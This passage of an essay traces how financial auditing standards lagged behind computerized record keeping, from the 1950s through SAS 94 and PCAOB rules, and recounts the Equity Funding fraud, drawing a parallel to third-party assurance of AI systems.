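# How auditing fell behind computerized record keeping, and what that implies for AI audits

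## How an audit works and what computers changed

In a financial audit, an accountant who is independent of the company examines its accounts, gathers evidence about the figures, and issues an opinion on whether the financial statements present the company's position fairly. Businesses began moving their accounts onto computers in the 1950s, and the rules for auditing those accounts followed in stages over the next half-century. That delay is relevant again because outside organizations are starting to assess AI systems while the rules for doing so are still forming.

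An audit is one form of assurance, which is an independent party's reasoned conclusion, for the benefit of others, on whether a claim meets stated criteria. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator created in 2002, sets the rules for auditing listed companies. Before that, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's own body, wrote the US standards. PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the current standard on an auditor's general duties, requires the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the financial statements contain no material misstatement from error or fraud. A misstatement is material if it is big enough to matter to someone using the accounts. Reasonable assurance means a high level of confidence, short of certainty. The company's managers are responsible for the statements, and the auditor is responsible for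 its opinion on them.

Shareholders, prospective shareholders, bondholders, lenders and other creditors rely on that opinion. The company pays for it, though in US listed companies the board's audit committee, rather than the chief executive, hires the auditor and sets the fee. People have long argued over this arrangement, and the two sides remain far apart. At a September 2021 meeting described in Thomson Reuters' *Saying audit quality is stronger than ever*, Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission, proposed that the law stop requiring audits and that investors vote every five years on whether they want one. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit firms, replied that audit quality had never been stronger.

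Auditors must follow auditing standards, but guidance is only advice. PCAOB says that auditors must comply with the standards and should "take into account" the interpretations published alongside them. A profession can therefore publish extensive advice about a new technology years before it requires anyone to follow it. *Auditing & EDP* (Davis, 1968) gave more than 300 pages of such advice on electronic data processing (EDP), the usual name for business computing at the time. The AICPA published the book, a task force of its members helped to draft it, and almost 100 other people in practice and industry commented on it. But according to its preface, the book had no official standing because the AICPA's governing council had not acted on it, so auditors could ignore it without breaking any rule.

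### Controls, tests and the audit risk model

Auditors rarely check every transaction. They rely partly on the company's internal control, the procedures it uses to prevent or catch errors and fraud in its records, such as requiring a second signature on large payments or comparing the cash book with the bank statement each month. Controls have limits however well they are designed. PCAOB's *Consideration of Internal Control in a Financial Statement Audit*, a standard the board has since replaced, mentions, for example, that employees can collude and that managers can override the procedures they are supposed to enforce.

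A test of controls checks whether these procedures work. Suppose every payment needs a manager's approval, and the auditor will tolerate up to 5 percent of payments lacking it. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's current standard on sampling, gives figures for a case like this. If a sample of 60 items contains no lapses, the auditor may accept that the true rate is probably below 5 percent. If it contains two or more, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is too great. If 5 percent of payments lacked approval, the chance of finding no lapses in a random sample of 60 would be 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 4.6 percent.

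A substantive test directly checks the recorded amounts. The auditor might write to customers and ask them to confirm what they owe. In another of PCAOB's examples, the auditor examines every twentieth item in a population of 1,000, finds overstatements of $3,000 among those 50 items, and projects an overstatement of $60,000 for the whole population. Confirming the debts in the books can't reveal a debt that the company never entered. To find missing sales, the auditor has to start with something outside the sales ledger, such as the shipping documents.

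The two kinds of test can stand in for each other, up to a point. Auditors express the trade-off in a formula called the audit risk model:

AR = IR × CR × DR

PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines the terms, in substance, as follows.

- AR, audit risk, is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on statements that contain a material misstatement.
- IR, inherent risk, is the susceptibility of an item in the accounts to material misstatement, before any controls come into play.
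- CR, control risk, is the risk that the company's controls will fail to prevent such a misstatement or to catch it in time.
- DR, detection risk, is the risk that the auditor's own procedures will miss it.

Inherent risk and control risk belong to the company, and the auditor can only assess them. Detection risk is the part the auditor can change, by doing more or better substantive testing. So the useful form of the equation is DR = AR / (IR × CR).

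Suppose an auditor accepts an audit risk of 5 percent and sets inherent risk at 100 percent, the most cautious assumption. If the controls would stop a material misstatement about half the time, control risk is 50 percent, and the allowable detection risk is 0.05 / (1 × 0.5), or 10 percent. If the auditor places no trust in the controls, control risk is 100 percent and detection risk can be no more than 5 percent, so the auditor has to test more. For example, if 5 percent of the entries in an account are wrong and a single bad entry would alert the auditor, a random sample of 45 entries has a 90 percent chance of containing at least one. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes 59 entries.

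The model is less precise than it looks. PCAOB warns that it leaves out factors that may affect each risk, and the percentages going into it are judgments. PCAOB's version splits detection risk in two, separating detailed tests from broader procedures such as comparing one year's figures with another's. The numbers above match its table when those broader procedures catch nothing. The direction of the reasoning is more reliable than the numbers and predates the notation. Under the standard in force when Davis wrote, auditors already had to study internal control and use the result to decide how much other testing to do.

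An auditor who wants to assess control risk below the maximum must test the controls to justify the lower assessment. This was manageable when the controls consisted of clerks, initials and carbon copies.

### From the ledger to the program

In a manual system, many people handle the books. Price Waterhouse's *In-Line Electronic Accounting, Internal Control and Audit Trail*, a booklet the accounting firm wrote for IBM, describes how the work of one clerk checks the work of the next. The clerk who keeps customers' accounts provides a check on the clerk who analyzes sales, and the sales analysis provides a check on the stock records. A clerk who wants to hide a theft therefore has to fool the other clerks or recruit them.

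The booklet then follows a single order through the IBM 305 RAMAC, an early machine with a large disk memory. An operator feeds in one punched card. The machine finds the customer's record, compares the quantity ordered with the stock on hand, prices the goods, prints the invoice and reduces the stock balance. It compares the customer's debt with the credit limit and, if there is room, adds the sale to the account. All this happens in one uninterrupted run, and the invoice may be the only output a person can read. The machine replaces a chain of clerks, which also removes the checks that came from dividing the work among them.

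Some of those checks reappeared inside the program. In Davis's example, even the most junior clerk usually reacts when an item on a shipping document doesn't match anything on the price list, but a computer does so only if a programmer has foreseen the case. Otherwise it may send the customer an invoice for $0 and update the accounts to match. Still, Davis wrote that in most instances a program could make more extensive checks than people had made by hand. Whether a particular company's program did so depended on its code.

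His review of a computer system separated controls into two sets, and auditors still use this division. General controls cover the whole computer operation, such as who may change programs or data. Application controls belong to one program or process, such as a limit on the hourly rate a payroll program will accept.

Davis reports a fraud that shows how much application controls depend on general controls. A programmer at a company that processed a bank's accounts sometimes also operated the computer. One of his programs listed overdrawn accounts. While operating the computer, he inserted a patch that made the program skip his own account, which he then overdrew. The overdraft list was a good application control, and it still worked for every other customer. But the company lacked the general control that should have protected it, a separation between the people who write programs and the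 people who run them. The fraud was discovered by luck, when the computer broke down and staff had to prepare the list by hand.

Computers also changed the audit trail, the records that let someone trace a transaction from its source document to the accounts and back. A paper ledger keeps its history because each new entry is written below the last. Haskins & Sells' *Internal control in electronic accounting systems* (1965), a guide from another large accounting firm, explains that a computer "posts" to a ledger on magnetic tape by first erasing the previous balance. The computer also no longer needs a printed journal to calculate totals. Nobody can watch the processing or read the tape without a machine and a suitable program.

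In the 1960s, most of the systems auditors met still printed enough detail for a fairly conventional audit, and Davis thought that many writers had exaggerated the change. Managers needed the trail themselves, because customers query their bills and divisional heads want to know what someone has charged to their budgets. Internal Revenue Service guidelines issued in 1964 also required computerized records to let an examiner trace any transaction back to its source or forward to a final total. But while paper bookkeeping produced a trail as a by-product, on a computer somebody might have to decide to produce one and accept the cost.

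This troubled auditors because, under the risk model, a computer could weaken both of their sources of evidence for the same client. If the auditor has not tested the program that contains the controls, control risk stays at or near the maximum and the auditor must rely on substantive tests. But those tests need records, and according to PCAOB's older internal control standard, substantive tests alone give significantly less assurance when the evidence of a transaction exists only in electronic form.

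### Auditing around and through the computer

Auditors responded to computers in two broad ways. Auditing around the computer means comparing a system's inputs with its outputs, without examining the program. Auditing through the computer means testing the program and the controls built into it.

Davis disliked these names because "around the computer" might suggest to some auditors that they could ignore the machine. He insisted that even an auditor who worked entirely from printouts had to consider who ran the installation, how it handled rejected transactions and who could alter the files. He instead called the two approaches auditing "without using the computer" and "using the computer". He favored neither, and thought the choice depended on cost and effectiveness in the particular case.

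He pictured the program as a "black box" when the auditor worked without the computer. The auditor takes a known input, such as a batch of time sheets, and a known output, such as the payroll register, and infers what must have happened in between. In practice, auditors recalculated some employees' pay by hand, traced entries back to their source documents and read the error listings, which showed the transactions the program had rejected.

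Davis acknowledged that the method can miss program errors that don't affect the sampled output, and that missing controls are even harder to detect. When an error listing shows that the program rejected an impossible entry, the auditor has evidence that a control exists. When the listing shows no such rejection, the control may be absent, or nobody may have made that mistake during the period. Davis argued that other checks would catch many of the errors a deficient program let through. For example, a clerk can add up a batch of invoices before processing and compare the total with the computer's afterward. His argument is reasonable for lost or duplicated items, but less so for a program that applies the wrong rule to every item and still produces totals that agree with one another.

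So Davis considered the method suitable for systems that collected transactions in batches, began with handwritten or typed documents, and printed their results in detail, often after each run. Many computer systems of the period did little more than the punched-card or manual systems they had replaced, and for these he found the method satisfactory and the most economical. The method became doubtful when the output consisted only of summaries, when the volume or variety of transactions made tracing impractical, or when one entry updated several files at once with no printout in between. He gives the example of an insurer whose computer calculates the unearned premium on every policy each month but prints only the grand total, leaving the auditor no individual figures to trace.

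There the auditor could watch the client's own program process test data, which are made-up transactions, some valid and some deliberately wrong. To find out whether the payroll program rejects a rate above $10 an hour, the auditor submits one and looks at the result. Davis reasoned that one example of each type of transaction is enough, because a given program treats all transactions of one type alike. His payroll example has five conditions to check, which could combine in 32 ways, but the program's logic makes most of the combinations irrelevant, so six test transactions are enough.

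Test data also had problems, and Davis called its applicability "severely restricted". A test examines a program at one moment, but the audit covers a year. The auditor can use the result to support a conclusion about the year's accounts only after establishing that the same program processed them, or working out what any changes did. To do this, the auditor may have to rely on the client's general controls over program changes, or supervise a rerun of real transactions on the tested version. The auditor still has to examine source documents, because a correct program can process false data.

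The overdraft patch would have been hard to catch with either approach. Test data with an invented overdrawn customer would have produced a correct listing, because the patch affected only one account. An auditor working from printouts would have needed to pick that account from the full list of balances and notice that it was missing from the overdraft report. Keeping programmers away from the machine was better protection.

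### Third-party AI assurance and access

Third-party AI assurance is the assessment of an AI system, or of its developer's practices, by an organization independent of the developer. How much the assessor can learn depends on access. With black-box access, the assessor can only give the system inputs and see its outputs. White-box access extends to the model's internal workings, but not necessarily to the training data or the developer's internal records, so a description of an assessment has to state separately whether the assessor saw those. Davis's auditor chose to treat the program as a black box and could stop doing so when the printouts became too sparse, but an assessor with only black-box access to an AI system does not have that choice.

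## How long the standards took: the record of published rules

The standards lag is the time between a technology's spread among audited organizations and a binding auditing standard that deals with it. Davis dates the first business computer installation to 1954, and the AICPA issued its first auditing standard devoted to computers in 1974, which gives a first estimate of twenty years. But a single installation does not show that computers had spread, and the 1974 standard left auditors considerable room to avoid the computer. The lag ranges from about ten to forty-seven years, depending on when one considers computers to have spread and which standard one counts as dealing with them.

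### The rules before 1974

Auditors of computerized companies already had duties during those twenty years, under a short list of general standards that did not mention computers. The AICPA's members had adopted the standards, and GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reprinted them in one of its publications. The standards required adequate technical training, due professional care and "a proper study and evaluation" of internal control, as a basis for relying on it and for deciding how much to test.

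Davis reasoned that auditing standards follow from the purpose of an audit, so they should hold whatever machines keep the books, and only the procedures have to change. On this view, an auditor who ignored a client's computer in 1965 was already breaking the rules, because a proper study of a company's internal control has to include the part inside the computer. That seems right in principle, but in practice a duty this general gave auditors little idea of what to do, and gave anyone reviewing the audit afterward little to measure it against.

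Some firms wrote their own instructions, which applied only to their own staff. Haskins & Sells issued its guide in January 1965 and tied it to the existing duty to study internal control before relying on it. To meet that duty, auditors needed to know how to study internal control in an electronic system.

The tax authority also moved well before the AICPA. In 1964, the Internal Revenue Service issued Revenue Procedure 64-12, which set out what it expected of companies that kept their accounts on computers. A company had to make transactions traceable in both directions, write out its general ledger to match its tax periods, and keep invoices and vouchers accessible to examiners. If it did not print transactions when it processed them, its system had to be able to reconstruct them. It also had to keep a description of the applications, procedures and controls in the computerized part of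 its accounting, with the dates of important changes.

The procedure bound taxpayers, not auditors, but auditors stood to benefit from it. For instance, a dated record of program changes would help an auditor show that the program tested in December had also processed the March transactions. Davis included the tax guidelines in his chapter on the audit trail.

His own book came out in 1968, two years after the AICPA appointed the task force behind it. Its stated purposes included providing a starting point for a consensus of expert opinion and suggesting methods where auditors still lacked experience. The AICPA took six more years to turn any of this into a rule.

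### From a special topic to every audit

By then the AICPA was publishing its rules in a numbered series, the Statements on Auditing Standards (SAS). Rule 202 of the AICPA's code of ethics required members to comply with these standards, including the many that described their contents as "guidance". The standards varied in how much they required. SAS 20 made auditors report serious control weaknesses to senior management and the board, while SAS 23, on comparing figures for consistency, required no specific procedure. The date of a standard therefore has to be read together with what it required auditors to do.

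SAS 3, the AICPA's *Effects of EDP on the auditor's study and evaluation of internal control* (1974), applied the earlier rules' distinction between accounting and administrative controls to the computer department. Auditors had to study accounting controls, which protect assets and keep the financial records reliable. Administrative controls, which concern the running of the business more generally, fell outside the audit. If a program performed accounting controls, the auditor had to study them and understand the whole system, including its computerized parts, well enough to identify the controls that mattered. SAS 3 also made the division between general controls and application controls binding.

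Under the general standard, however, auditors studied internal control as a basis for relying on it, so an auditor who did not plan to rely on the computer's controls had much less reason to examine them. Auditors could still audit around the computer if they did enough substantive testing to make up for it. Three years later, the AICPA published a companion volume, *Auditor's study and evaluation of internal control in EDP systems* (1977), but it was an audit guide and added no new standard.

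In 1978, a commission that the AICPA had set up to examine auditors' responsibilities recommended that auditors review and test the entire accounting control system, which it said went "beyond what is now required". GAO (1979) quoted the recommendation in support of its own supplemental standards for government audits, which took effect on January 1, 1980. The agency's head, Elmer Staats, explained in the foreword that audits of computer-based systems were not good enough to assure proper results.

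The three supplemental standards required auditors to review the design of new data processing systems during development, review the general controls and establish that they were working, and review the controls in individual applications. GAO justified the early review by describing how systems had changed. Payroll, personnel and labor-cost programs had once run separately, each with its own files. In newer systems, the output of one program went straight into the next without anyone looking at it, so a weakness in one place could cause errors in several others. GAO also warned auditors against joining the design team, because they would later have to judge its work.

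These rules were stricter than SAS 3 in one important respect, because auditors had to review general and application controls whether or not they wanted to rely on them. The requirement for a design review was less strict. GAO conceded that internal auditors might need their managers' permission to do it and that external auditors might need a separate engagement. If management still refused after the auditor warned of the dangers, the auditor had no further responsibility for the review. The standards covered government organizations and programs, so the auditor of an ordinary private company could continue to follow SAS 3.

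For that auditor the next change came in July 1984 with SAS 48, the AICPA's *Effects of computer processing on the examination of financial statements* (1984). It replaced SAS 3 and put the subject into the standard on planning an audit. Thompson, Waters and Alderman (1986), in *Planning and Supervision of an Audit Engagement Under SAS No. 48*, listed what auditors now had to consider at the outset if the client used a computer:

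- how far the client used it in each significant accounting application
- how complex the operation was, including any use of an outside service center
- how the client organized its computer department
- whether the data the auditor needed would still be available
- whether the auditor should use a computer to carry out the tests.

The fourth item matters most for what came later. Some files existed only briefly or only in machine-readable form, and some transactions had no input document because staff typed them directly into the system. An auditor who arrived after the year-end might find nothing to examine, so auditors might have to do the work earlier or ask the client to keep certain data.

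SAS 48 also covered the use of computer specialists. Under SAS 11, from 1975, auditors could use the findings of outside specialists such as actuaries and engineers without treating them as members of the audit team. Under SAS 48, however, a computer specialist counted as an assistant, whether an employee or an outsider, and the auditor in charge had to supervise and evaluate the work. Thompson and colleagues concluded that supervisors would need far more computer knowledge than before, since they couldn't sensibly review work they didn't understand. But they also wrote that the standard gave firms only "a subtle hint" that they might benefit from having a computer specialist on staff. The auditor in charge still decided whether the audit needed one.

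SAS 55, which the AICPA issued in 1988, closed the remaining gap. It took effect for audits of periods beginning on or after January 1, 1990, according to the version the PCAOB later kept in its archive. It removed the general standard's wording about studying internal control as a basis for relying on it. Auditors now had to obtain "a sufficient understanding" of internal control to plan every audit, even if they intended to ignore the controls and test every balance directly.

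However, auditors could understand a control without testing it. The PCAOB's archived text distinguishes learning that the client uses a control from learning how consistently the control worked over the year. The auditor had to do the first in every audit. If the payroll program had a limit on hourly rates, the auditor might need to know that the limit existed and was in use, but could still assess control risk at the maximum and never check whether the limit had worked.

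### When substantive tests are not enough

Until then, the standards had assumed that an auditor who distrusted the controls could always do more substantive testing instead. SAS 80, from December 1996, dropped that assumption. Journal of Accountancy's *SAS no. 80* (1997) quoted James Brown, who chaired the task force behind the standard, on what auditors lose without paper documents. An original paper document carries some presumption that it is genuine, and alterations to it often show, whereas a changed electronic file may look exactly like an unchanged one. An auditor searching a database also has no obvious way to tell whether the search returned everything.

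SAS 80 required auditors to recognize that where a company handles much of its information electronically, substantive tests alone might not reduce detection risk to an acceptable level. In that case, they would normally test the controls too. If they still could not gather enough evidence, they had to qualify their opinion or decline to give one.

In the audit risk model, with audit risk at 5 percent and inherent risk at 100 percent, as before, an auditor with good paper records can sample enough to avoid relying on any control. If the records exist only inside the client's system, a faulty program could have dropped or altered entries without leaving a sign, and substantive tests might not get detection risk below 20 percent. Control risk can then be at most 0.05 / (1 × 0.20), or 25 percent, and the auditor has to test the controls and find them good enough to justify that figure. If they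 aren't, more sampling from the same unreliable records won't help.

In January 1997, the AICPA published *The Information Technology Age*, a practical companion with case studies and explanations of electronic evidence. Like Davis's book, it was only advisory.

SAS 94, the AICPA's *The Effect of Information Technology on the Auditor's Consideration of Internal Control* (2001), added the argument to the main standard on internal control. Auditors could still assess control risk at the maximum because testing the controls would be inefficient, but now only if they were satisfied that substantive tests alone would be enough.

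SAS 94 also described in much more detail what can go wrong. A company's technical staff may misunderstand how an order system processes sales and introduce an error when they adapt it for a new product line. Or they may design the change correctly, but the programmer may misread the design. A program may correctly list every transaction above a certain size for a manager to review, but the manager may not know what the list is for. The auditor needs to understand the controls more fully when, for example, a company bills a large volume of services by computer at complicated rates that change often.

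SAS 94 also specified which of the last steps in preparing the accounts auditors had to understand. According to Journal of Accountancy's *IT and the Audit* (2001), auditors already had to understand the financial reporting process, but earlier standards had not specified which parts. SAS 94 included both the automated and the manual procedures that companies use to produce their statements. The magazine dates the standard to April 2001, while the standard's cover is dated May. It applied to periods beginning on or after June 1, 2001, so for companies whose financial year is the calendar year, it first governed the 2002 accounts.

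The PCAOB then became responsible for the standards for auditing listed companies. It adopted the existing ones and amended them. From late 2004, starting with larger companies, auditors had to perform substantive tests on every significant account, even if the company's controls looked good. Testing controls was therefore never enough by itself, and under SAS 94 substantive tests might not be enough either.

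US rules on how auditors assess automated systems had settled by 2010, after almost fifty years of catching up. That year the PCAOB adopted a new standard on risk, *Identifying and Assessing Risks of Material Misstatement*, whose appendix on automated systems is close to SAS 94, the 2001 standard. The auditor has to understand how the company uses information technology, which automated controls it depends on, and which general controls keep those working. The list of specific risks, such as unauthorized changes to programs, repeats the 2001 list nearly word for word. One of the few additions is the risk that a company may be unable to get at its data when it needs them.

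The standards have changed since, but in smaller steps. In 2024 the PCAOB adopted amendments on auditors' use of software to analyze electronic information, effective for financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. The amendments cover, among other things, whether the electronic information a company gives its auditor is reliable enough to analyze.

### Ten years or forty-seven

The table compares the dates of these rules with two starting points. The first is 1954, when Davis says a computer was first installed in a business. The second is mid-1964, because Davis reports that over half of the computers in place in mid-1967 had arrived in the previous three years.

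| Year | Rule or publication | What was new | Did it bind auditors? | Years from 1954 | Years from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Revenue Procedure 64-12 | Companies must keep computerized records traceable | No, it bound taxpayers | 10 | 0 |
| 1968 | Davis's book | Detailed methods for auditing computerized accounts | No | 14 | 4 |
| 1974 | SAS 3 | Study of internal control extends to computer controls | Yes | 20 | 10 |
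| 1979 | GAO supplemental standards | Review of system design, general controls and application controls | Yes, in government audits, from 1980 | 25 | 15 |
| 1984 | SAS 48 | Auditors consider the client's computer when planning | Yes | 30 | 20 |
| 1988 | SAS 55 | Auditors must understand internal control in all audits | Yes, from 1990 | 34 | 24 |
| 1996 | SAS 80 | Substantive tests alone may not suffice | Yes | 42 | 32 |
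| 2001 | SAS 94 | Auditors must be satisfied before relying on substantive tests alone | Yes | 47 | 37 |
| 2010 | PCAOB risk standard | Auditors must understand specific technology risks and general controls | Yes, for listed companies | 56 | 46 |

The later starting point is fairer for SAS 3, because the lag should be measured from when the technology spread, and Davis dates the popular business machines to the early 1960s. Even in 1968 he thought that many accountants were just beginning to feel the effects. If the profession had written detailed rules in 1955, it would have written them for a handful of machines, most of which only copied the clerical routines they replaced. Davis's figures are rough, since sources differed by about 20 percent on the number of installations, but the number grew so fast that this difference doesn't matter.

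Ten years is still a long time when computer use is growing so quickly. Davis expected the number of computers to double in the three to four years after mid-1967. If it had kept doubling at that pace until SAS 3 appeared at the end of 1974, there would have been roughly four to six times as many computers as in mid-1967. The last few years of the wait would then have done the most harm, because most of the computerized audits done without a specific standard would have taken place in those years.

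People inside the profession have put the start of the delay earlier. The AICPA's *Response to the Issue* (1985), a report by its subcommittee on computer technology, described the profession as having been in a "reactive, catch-up posture" since the mid-1950s. This is a striking admission from the AICPA's own experts, but they were also asking the board of directors for a large program of action, and they based their judgment on professional experience without counting anything. Their complaint also covered examinations and training, not just auditing standards. The report is therefore better evidence that the profession was slow than that it was late by any particular number of years.

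The figure of 47 years has a different flaw. It counts from the first computer, so it includes years before most of the standard-setters' members had the problem that SAS 94 addressed. SAS 94 dealt with companies whose evidence existed only in electronic form, and few companies were like that in 1954, or even in 1964, when most systems still printed enough for a conventional audit.

The profession did have early notice of the problem, though. Davis's chapter on advanced systems proposed that auditors rely more on testing the system and its controls, and he had described systems that left too little printed detail to trace. By 1984, SAS 48 required auditors to plan for data that might exist only briefly or only on the machine. The AICPA drew the conclusion about substantive tests in 1996, 28 years after Davis's book and 12 years after SAS 48. These intervals seem a better measure of slowness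 than the 47 years, because they start after the problem had been described in print.

The most defensible figures are about ten years to a first binding rule and about twenty to a rule requiring auditors to consider the computer when planning any audit of a client that used one. The last step took even longer, partly because the technology kept changing. Scandals and new laws, as well as technology, influenced when each rule arrived.

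### Records kept by another company

Many smaller companies in the 1960s and 1970s did not own a computer and sent their payroll or sales records to a service center, a business that processed data for others. In 1968 Davis devoted a chapter to these centers, including a questionnaire for evaluating their controls. He later sat on the committee that wrote the AICPA's guide *Audits of Service-Center-Produced Records*, first published in 1974 and reprinted in 1980. According to its preface, many auditors were first encountering computerized accounts through service centers.

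With service centers, a company legally separate from the client now held the records and many of the controls, and the auditor had no automatic right to inspect it. Davis's auditor could visit the computer room on the client's own premises. A service center might also run the same standard program for dozens of customers, each with its own auditor wanting to examine the same controls.

The guide recommended a third-party review, in which one independent auditor would examine the service center and write a report for the customers' auditors to use when they evaluated their own clients' controls. This advice was less binding than a standard but more than a suggestion. A notice at the front of the guide warned AICPA members that they might have to justify departing from it.

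The binding rules for these reports took longer, arriving with SAS 44 in 1982. Two years later the AICPA circulated a draft revision of the old guide, *Audits of Service-Center-Produced Records* (1984), to take account of the new standards. The draft explains that customers needed protection because a service center could change its programs without telling them, and because a customer who thought a control was missing might have no power to insist on it.

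The draft described two kinds of report, using names that auditors still use. A Type 1 report covered only the design of the controls, so a sensible rule that nobody followed would pass. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tested whether the service center was following the controls. In either case, the customer's auditor remained responsible for deciding what the report meant for the customer's accounts. A report on a payroll center, for example, gives little evidence about whether the customer sent it the right hours.

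In 1992 the AICPA replaced SAS 44 with SAS 70, which covered both the auditors who write these reports and the auditors who use them. That was 18 years after the guide first proposed the arrangement. SAS 70 reports became common well outside financial auditing because customers began to treat them as general evidence that a supplier was competent or secure, although the reports were not designed to show that.

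Around 2011 the AICPA separated the two uses. A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect customers' financial statements, as SAS 70 reports had. A SOC 2 report covers controls over security and, if the supplier chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. Its main readers are customers and business partners. This kind of assurance began as a way to save auditors duplicate visits to a payroll bureau. Many technology companies now need a SOC 2 report to do business because customers often insist on one before signing a contract, although no auditing standard requires it.

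### Other countries

The accounting professions in Canada and Britain followed a similar course but relied more on advice. The Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants published *Computer Control Guidelines* in 1970 and *Computer Audit Guidelines* in 1975. The first came four years before SAS 3, but neither was a binding standard. In Britain, the Auditing Practices Committee issued a guideline on auditing in a computer environment in 1984, the same year as SAS 48.

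The International Federation of Accountants issued its guidelines at about that time. One of them, *The effects of an EDP environment on the study and evaluation of accounting systems and internal controls*, has almost the same title as SAS 3 and followed it by about a decade. National rules took precedence over these guidelines, so the guidelines bound auditors only in countries that adopted them. The AICPA seems to have been early among these bodies in issuing a binding rule.

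The similar dates suggest that the delay was not peculiar to American institutions. They are weak evidence for anything more, because these bodies read and borrowed from one another's work, and the same computer manufacturers sold to companies in all these countries.

The international rules have since become much more demanding. A 2019 revision of the international standard on risk assessment, ISA 315, applies to audits of financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2021. It requires auditors to identify which of a company's software applications are exposed to risks from its use of technology, and the general controls that address those risks. The AICPA, which still writes the standards for audits of unlisted US companies, adopted a similar revision in 2021.

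### What the dates leave out

Published rules show when auditors acquired a duty, but they are poor evidence of the practice lag, the time most auditors took to carry it out. In June 1977, two and a half years after SAS 3, EDP Analyzer's *The Importance of EDP Audit and Control* (1977) reported that most medium and large organizations had automated much of their work, especially their financial applications, but that the related control and audit procedures were not widely understood or practiced. The newsletter was reporting on a study by the Institute of Internal Auditors, so this finding concerns companies' own controls and internal auditors at least as much as the outside accountants whom SAS 3 bound. Still, it suggests that the problem did not end when SAS 3 was issued in 1974.

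Training was one obstacle, because a firm could have a duty to assess a computer system and hardly anyone able to do it. Davis wrote in 1968 that few auditors had learned about computers in their formal education, and he thought finding qualified staff was perhaps the firms' biggest difficulty. By 1975 an AICPA task force wanted an ordinary member of the audit staff to be able to chart a modest system and write a simple program. Ten years later, the AICPA's technology subcommittee complained that the profession's entrance examination no longer reflected what accountants encountered in practice.

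The dates can also make the profession look slower than its best members were. Haskins & Sells was instructing its staff on electronic systems nine years before SAS 3. When SAS 94 described general and application controls in 2001, the Journal of Accountancy noted that auditors had commonly used the distinction for many years. A new rule sometimes changed what careful firms did, and sometimes only made other firms adopt what careful firms were already doing. How often each happened can't be determined from the texts of the rules, and finding out requires surveys and experiments on auditors at work.

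## The Equity Funding fraud and the dispute over what it showed

The most notorious audit failure of the period came to light in March 1973, when US auditors still had no binding standard on computers. Equity Funding Corporation of America, a Los Angeles company that sold mutual funds and life insurance, had invented a large part of its business, and its auditors had approved the accounts year after year. Much of the publicity described a computer fraud, but the accounting profession's own inquiry concluded that ordinary auditing should have caught it. The lack of a standard may have done serious harm if the publicity was right, but if the inquiry was right, auditors already had the methods they needed.

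### Loans that nobody owed

The company's main product combined mutual fund shares with life insurance. In an example from the AICPA's *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975), a customer buys $1,000 of mutual fund shares, pledges them as security for a $400 loan from the company, and uses the loan to pay the first year's premium on a life insurance policy. In later years the customer buys more shares and borrows again. A program lasted ten years, according to the Fortune magazine article *Those daring young con men of equity funding* (Robertson, 1973). At the end, the customer sold enough shares to repay the loans. If the funds had done well, the remaining shares might be worth as much as the customer had paid in, and the insurance would have cost nothing.

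Each sale gave the company a loan to record as an asset and a commission to record as income. In about 1964, the year the company first sold its shares to the public, staff began recording both without a sale. Grosman (1976), the partner in charge of the audit after the collapse, describes the method in *How to audit a known fraud* from the records he examined. It took one accounting entry a month or a quarter, and did not involve a computer until at least 1969. Staff raised the total for customer loans in the ledger without adding individual borrowers to match. In the early years, the explanation inside the company was that the extra income came from stockbrokers who shared their commissions with it, and that it preferred not to show this openly.

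The aim was to raise the company's stock price, which rose from $6 a share in 1964 to $80 in 1969 (Flory and Cooper, 1976, *Equity Funding*). The company used its expensive stock to help buy other businesses. But the invented loans brought in no cash, and the company was always short of it.

### Policies on people who did not exist

In 1967 Equity Funding bought a life insurer, which it later renamed Equity Funding Life. Life insurers often pass some of their policies to other insurers, called reinsurers. The reinsurer pays a lump sum at the start, takes on the risk, and receives most of the premiums in later years. Equity Funding Life's reinsurers usually paid about 180 percent of the first year's premium, when 100 to 120 percent was more normal. Robertson attributes the high price to an unusual guarantee that customers accounting for 85 percent of the premiums would still be paying in the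 second year. Equity Funding Life kept the first year's premium, so it received the remaining 80 percent in cash.

Staff began inventing policies and selling them to reinsurers in 1969, according to the AICPA committee, or in 1970, according to Robertson. The reinsurers paid real cash, which the insurer counted as income. The next year, the reinsurers expected about 90 percent of the renewal premiums, but there were no customers to pay those premiums. Staff raised the money by inventing more policies and selling those too.

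A hypothetical calculation shows how quickly this grows. Suppose the insurer invents policies with $1 million in first-year premiums and receives $800,000. If 85 percent of the policies appear to renew each year, it owes the reinsurers $765,000 in the second year. To raise that, it has to invent policies with another $956,000 in premiums. In the third year it owes money on both batches and has to invent policies with $1.73 million more in premiums. After that the amount grows by about 80 percent a year, even if the insurer uses all the new cash to pay what it owes on the old policies. An accountant made a fuller estimate for Robertson, also starting from $1 million in premiums, and calculated that the company would have to invent more than $3.7 billion of insurance in the tenth year alone.

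The insurer recorded $2.2 billion of life insurance in force at the end of 1971, of which about $1.3 billion was fictitious. A year later, it recorded $3.2 billion, of which about $2.1 billion was fictitious.

Although the loans and the policies look like two halves of one scheme, staff never made them match. The accounts between the parent company and its insurer therefore failed to balance, and at the end of each year staff closed the gap with more inventions. In 1972 the parent supposedly settled a $24 million debt to the insurer by handing over bonds, which did not exist. When the company filed for bankruptcy protection in April 1973, its books contained $143.4 million of fictitious or fraudulently inflated assets, which the AICPA committee broke down as follows:

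- $62.3 million of loans to customers
- $37.7 million of other assets, including $21.8 million that two foreign shell companies, both secretly under Equity Funding's control, supposedly owed it
- $35.4 million for the parent's investment in the insurer, which was worthless once the false securities came out of the insurer's books
- $8 million of commercial paper, or short-term company debt, that the parent had never bought.

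The court-appointed trustee also subtracted $42.1 million for write-downs and corrections that did not necessarily involve fraud, bringing the total reduction to $185.5 million.

### What the computer did

By the later years the company kept nearly all its books on computers. According to the committee, staff still made the main false entries by hand and used the computer to produce records that supported them.

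In 1972, and perhaps earlier, staff used the computer to rebuild the life insurer's journals, policy files and general ledger for the entire year. This spread the fictitious business over the months, because a single large batch might have looked suspicious. Staff also falsified the insurer's expenses to keep them in proportion to its premiums, and recorded cancellations and deaths among the imaginary customers at a plausible rate. The company even paid state premium taxes on the false policies. Clerks could have rewritten a year's books by hand, but it would have been an enormous job.

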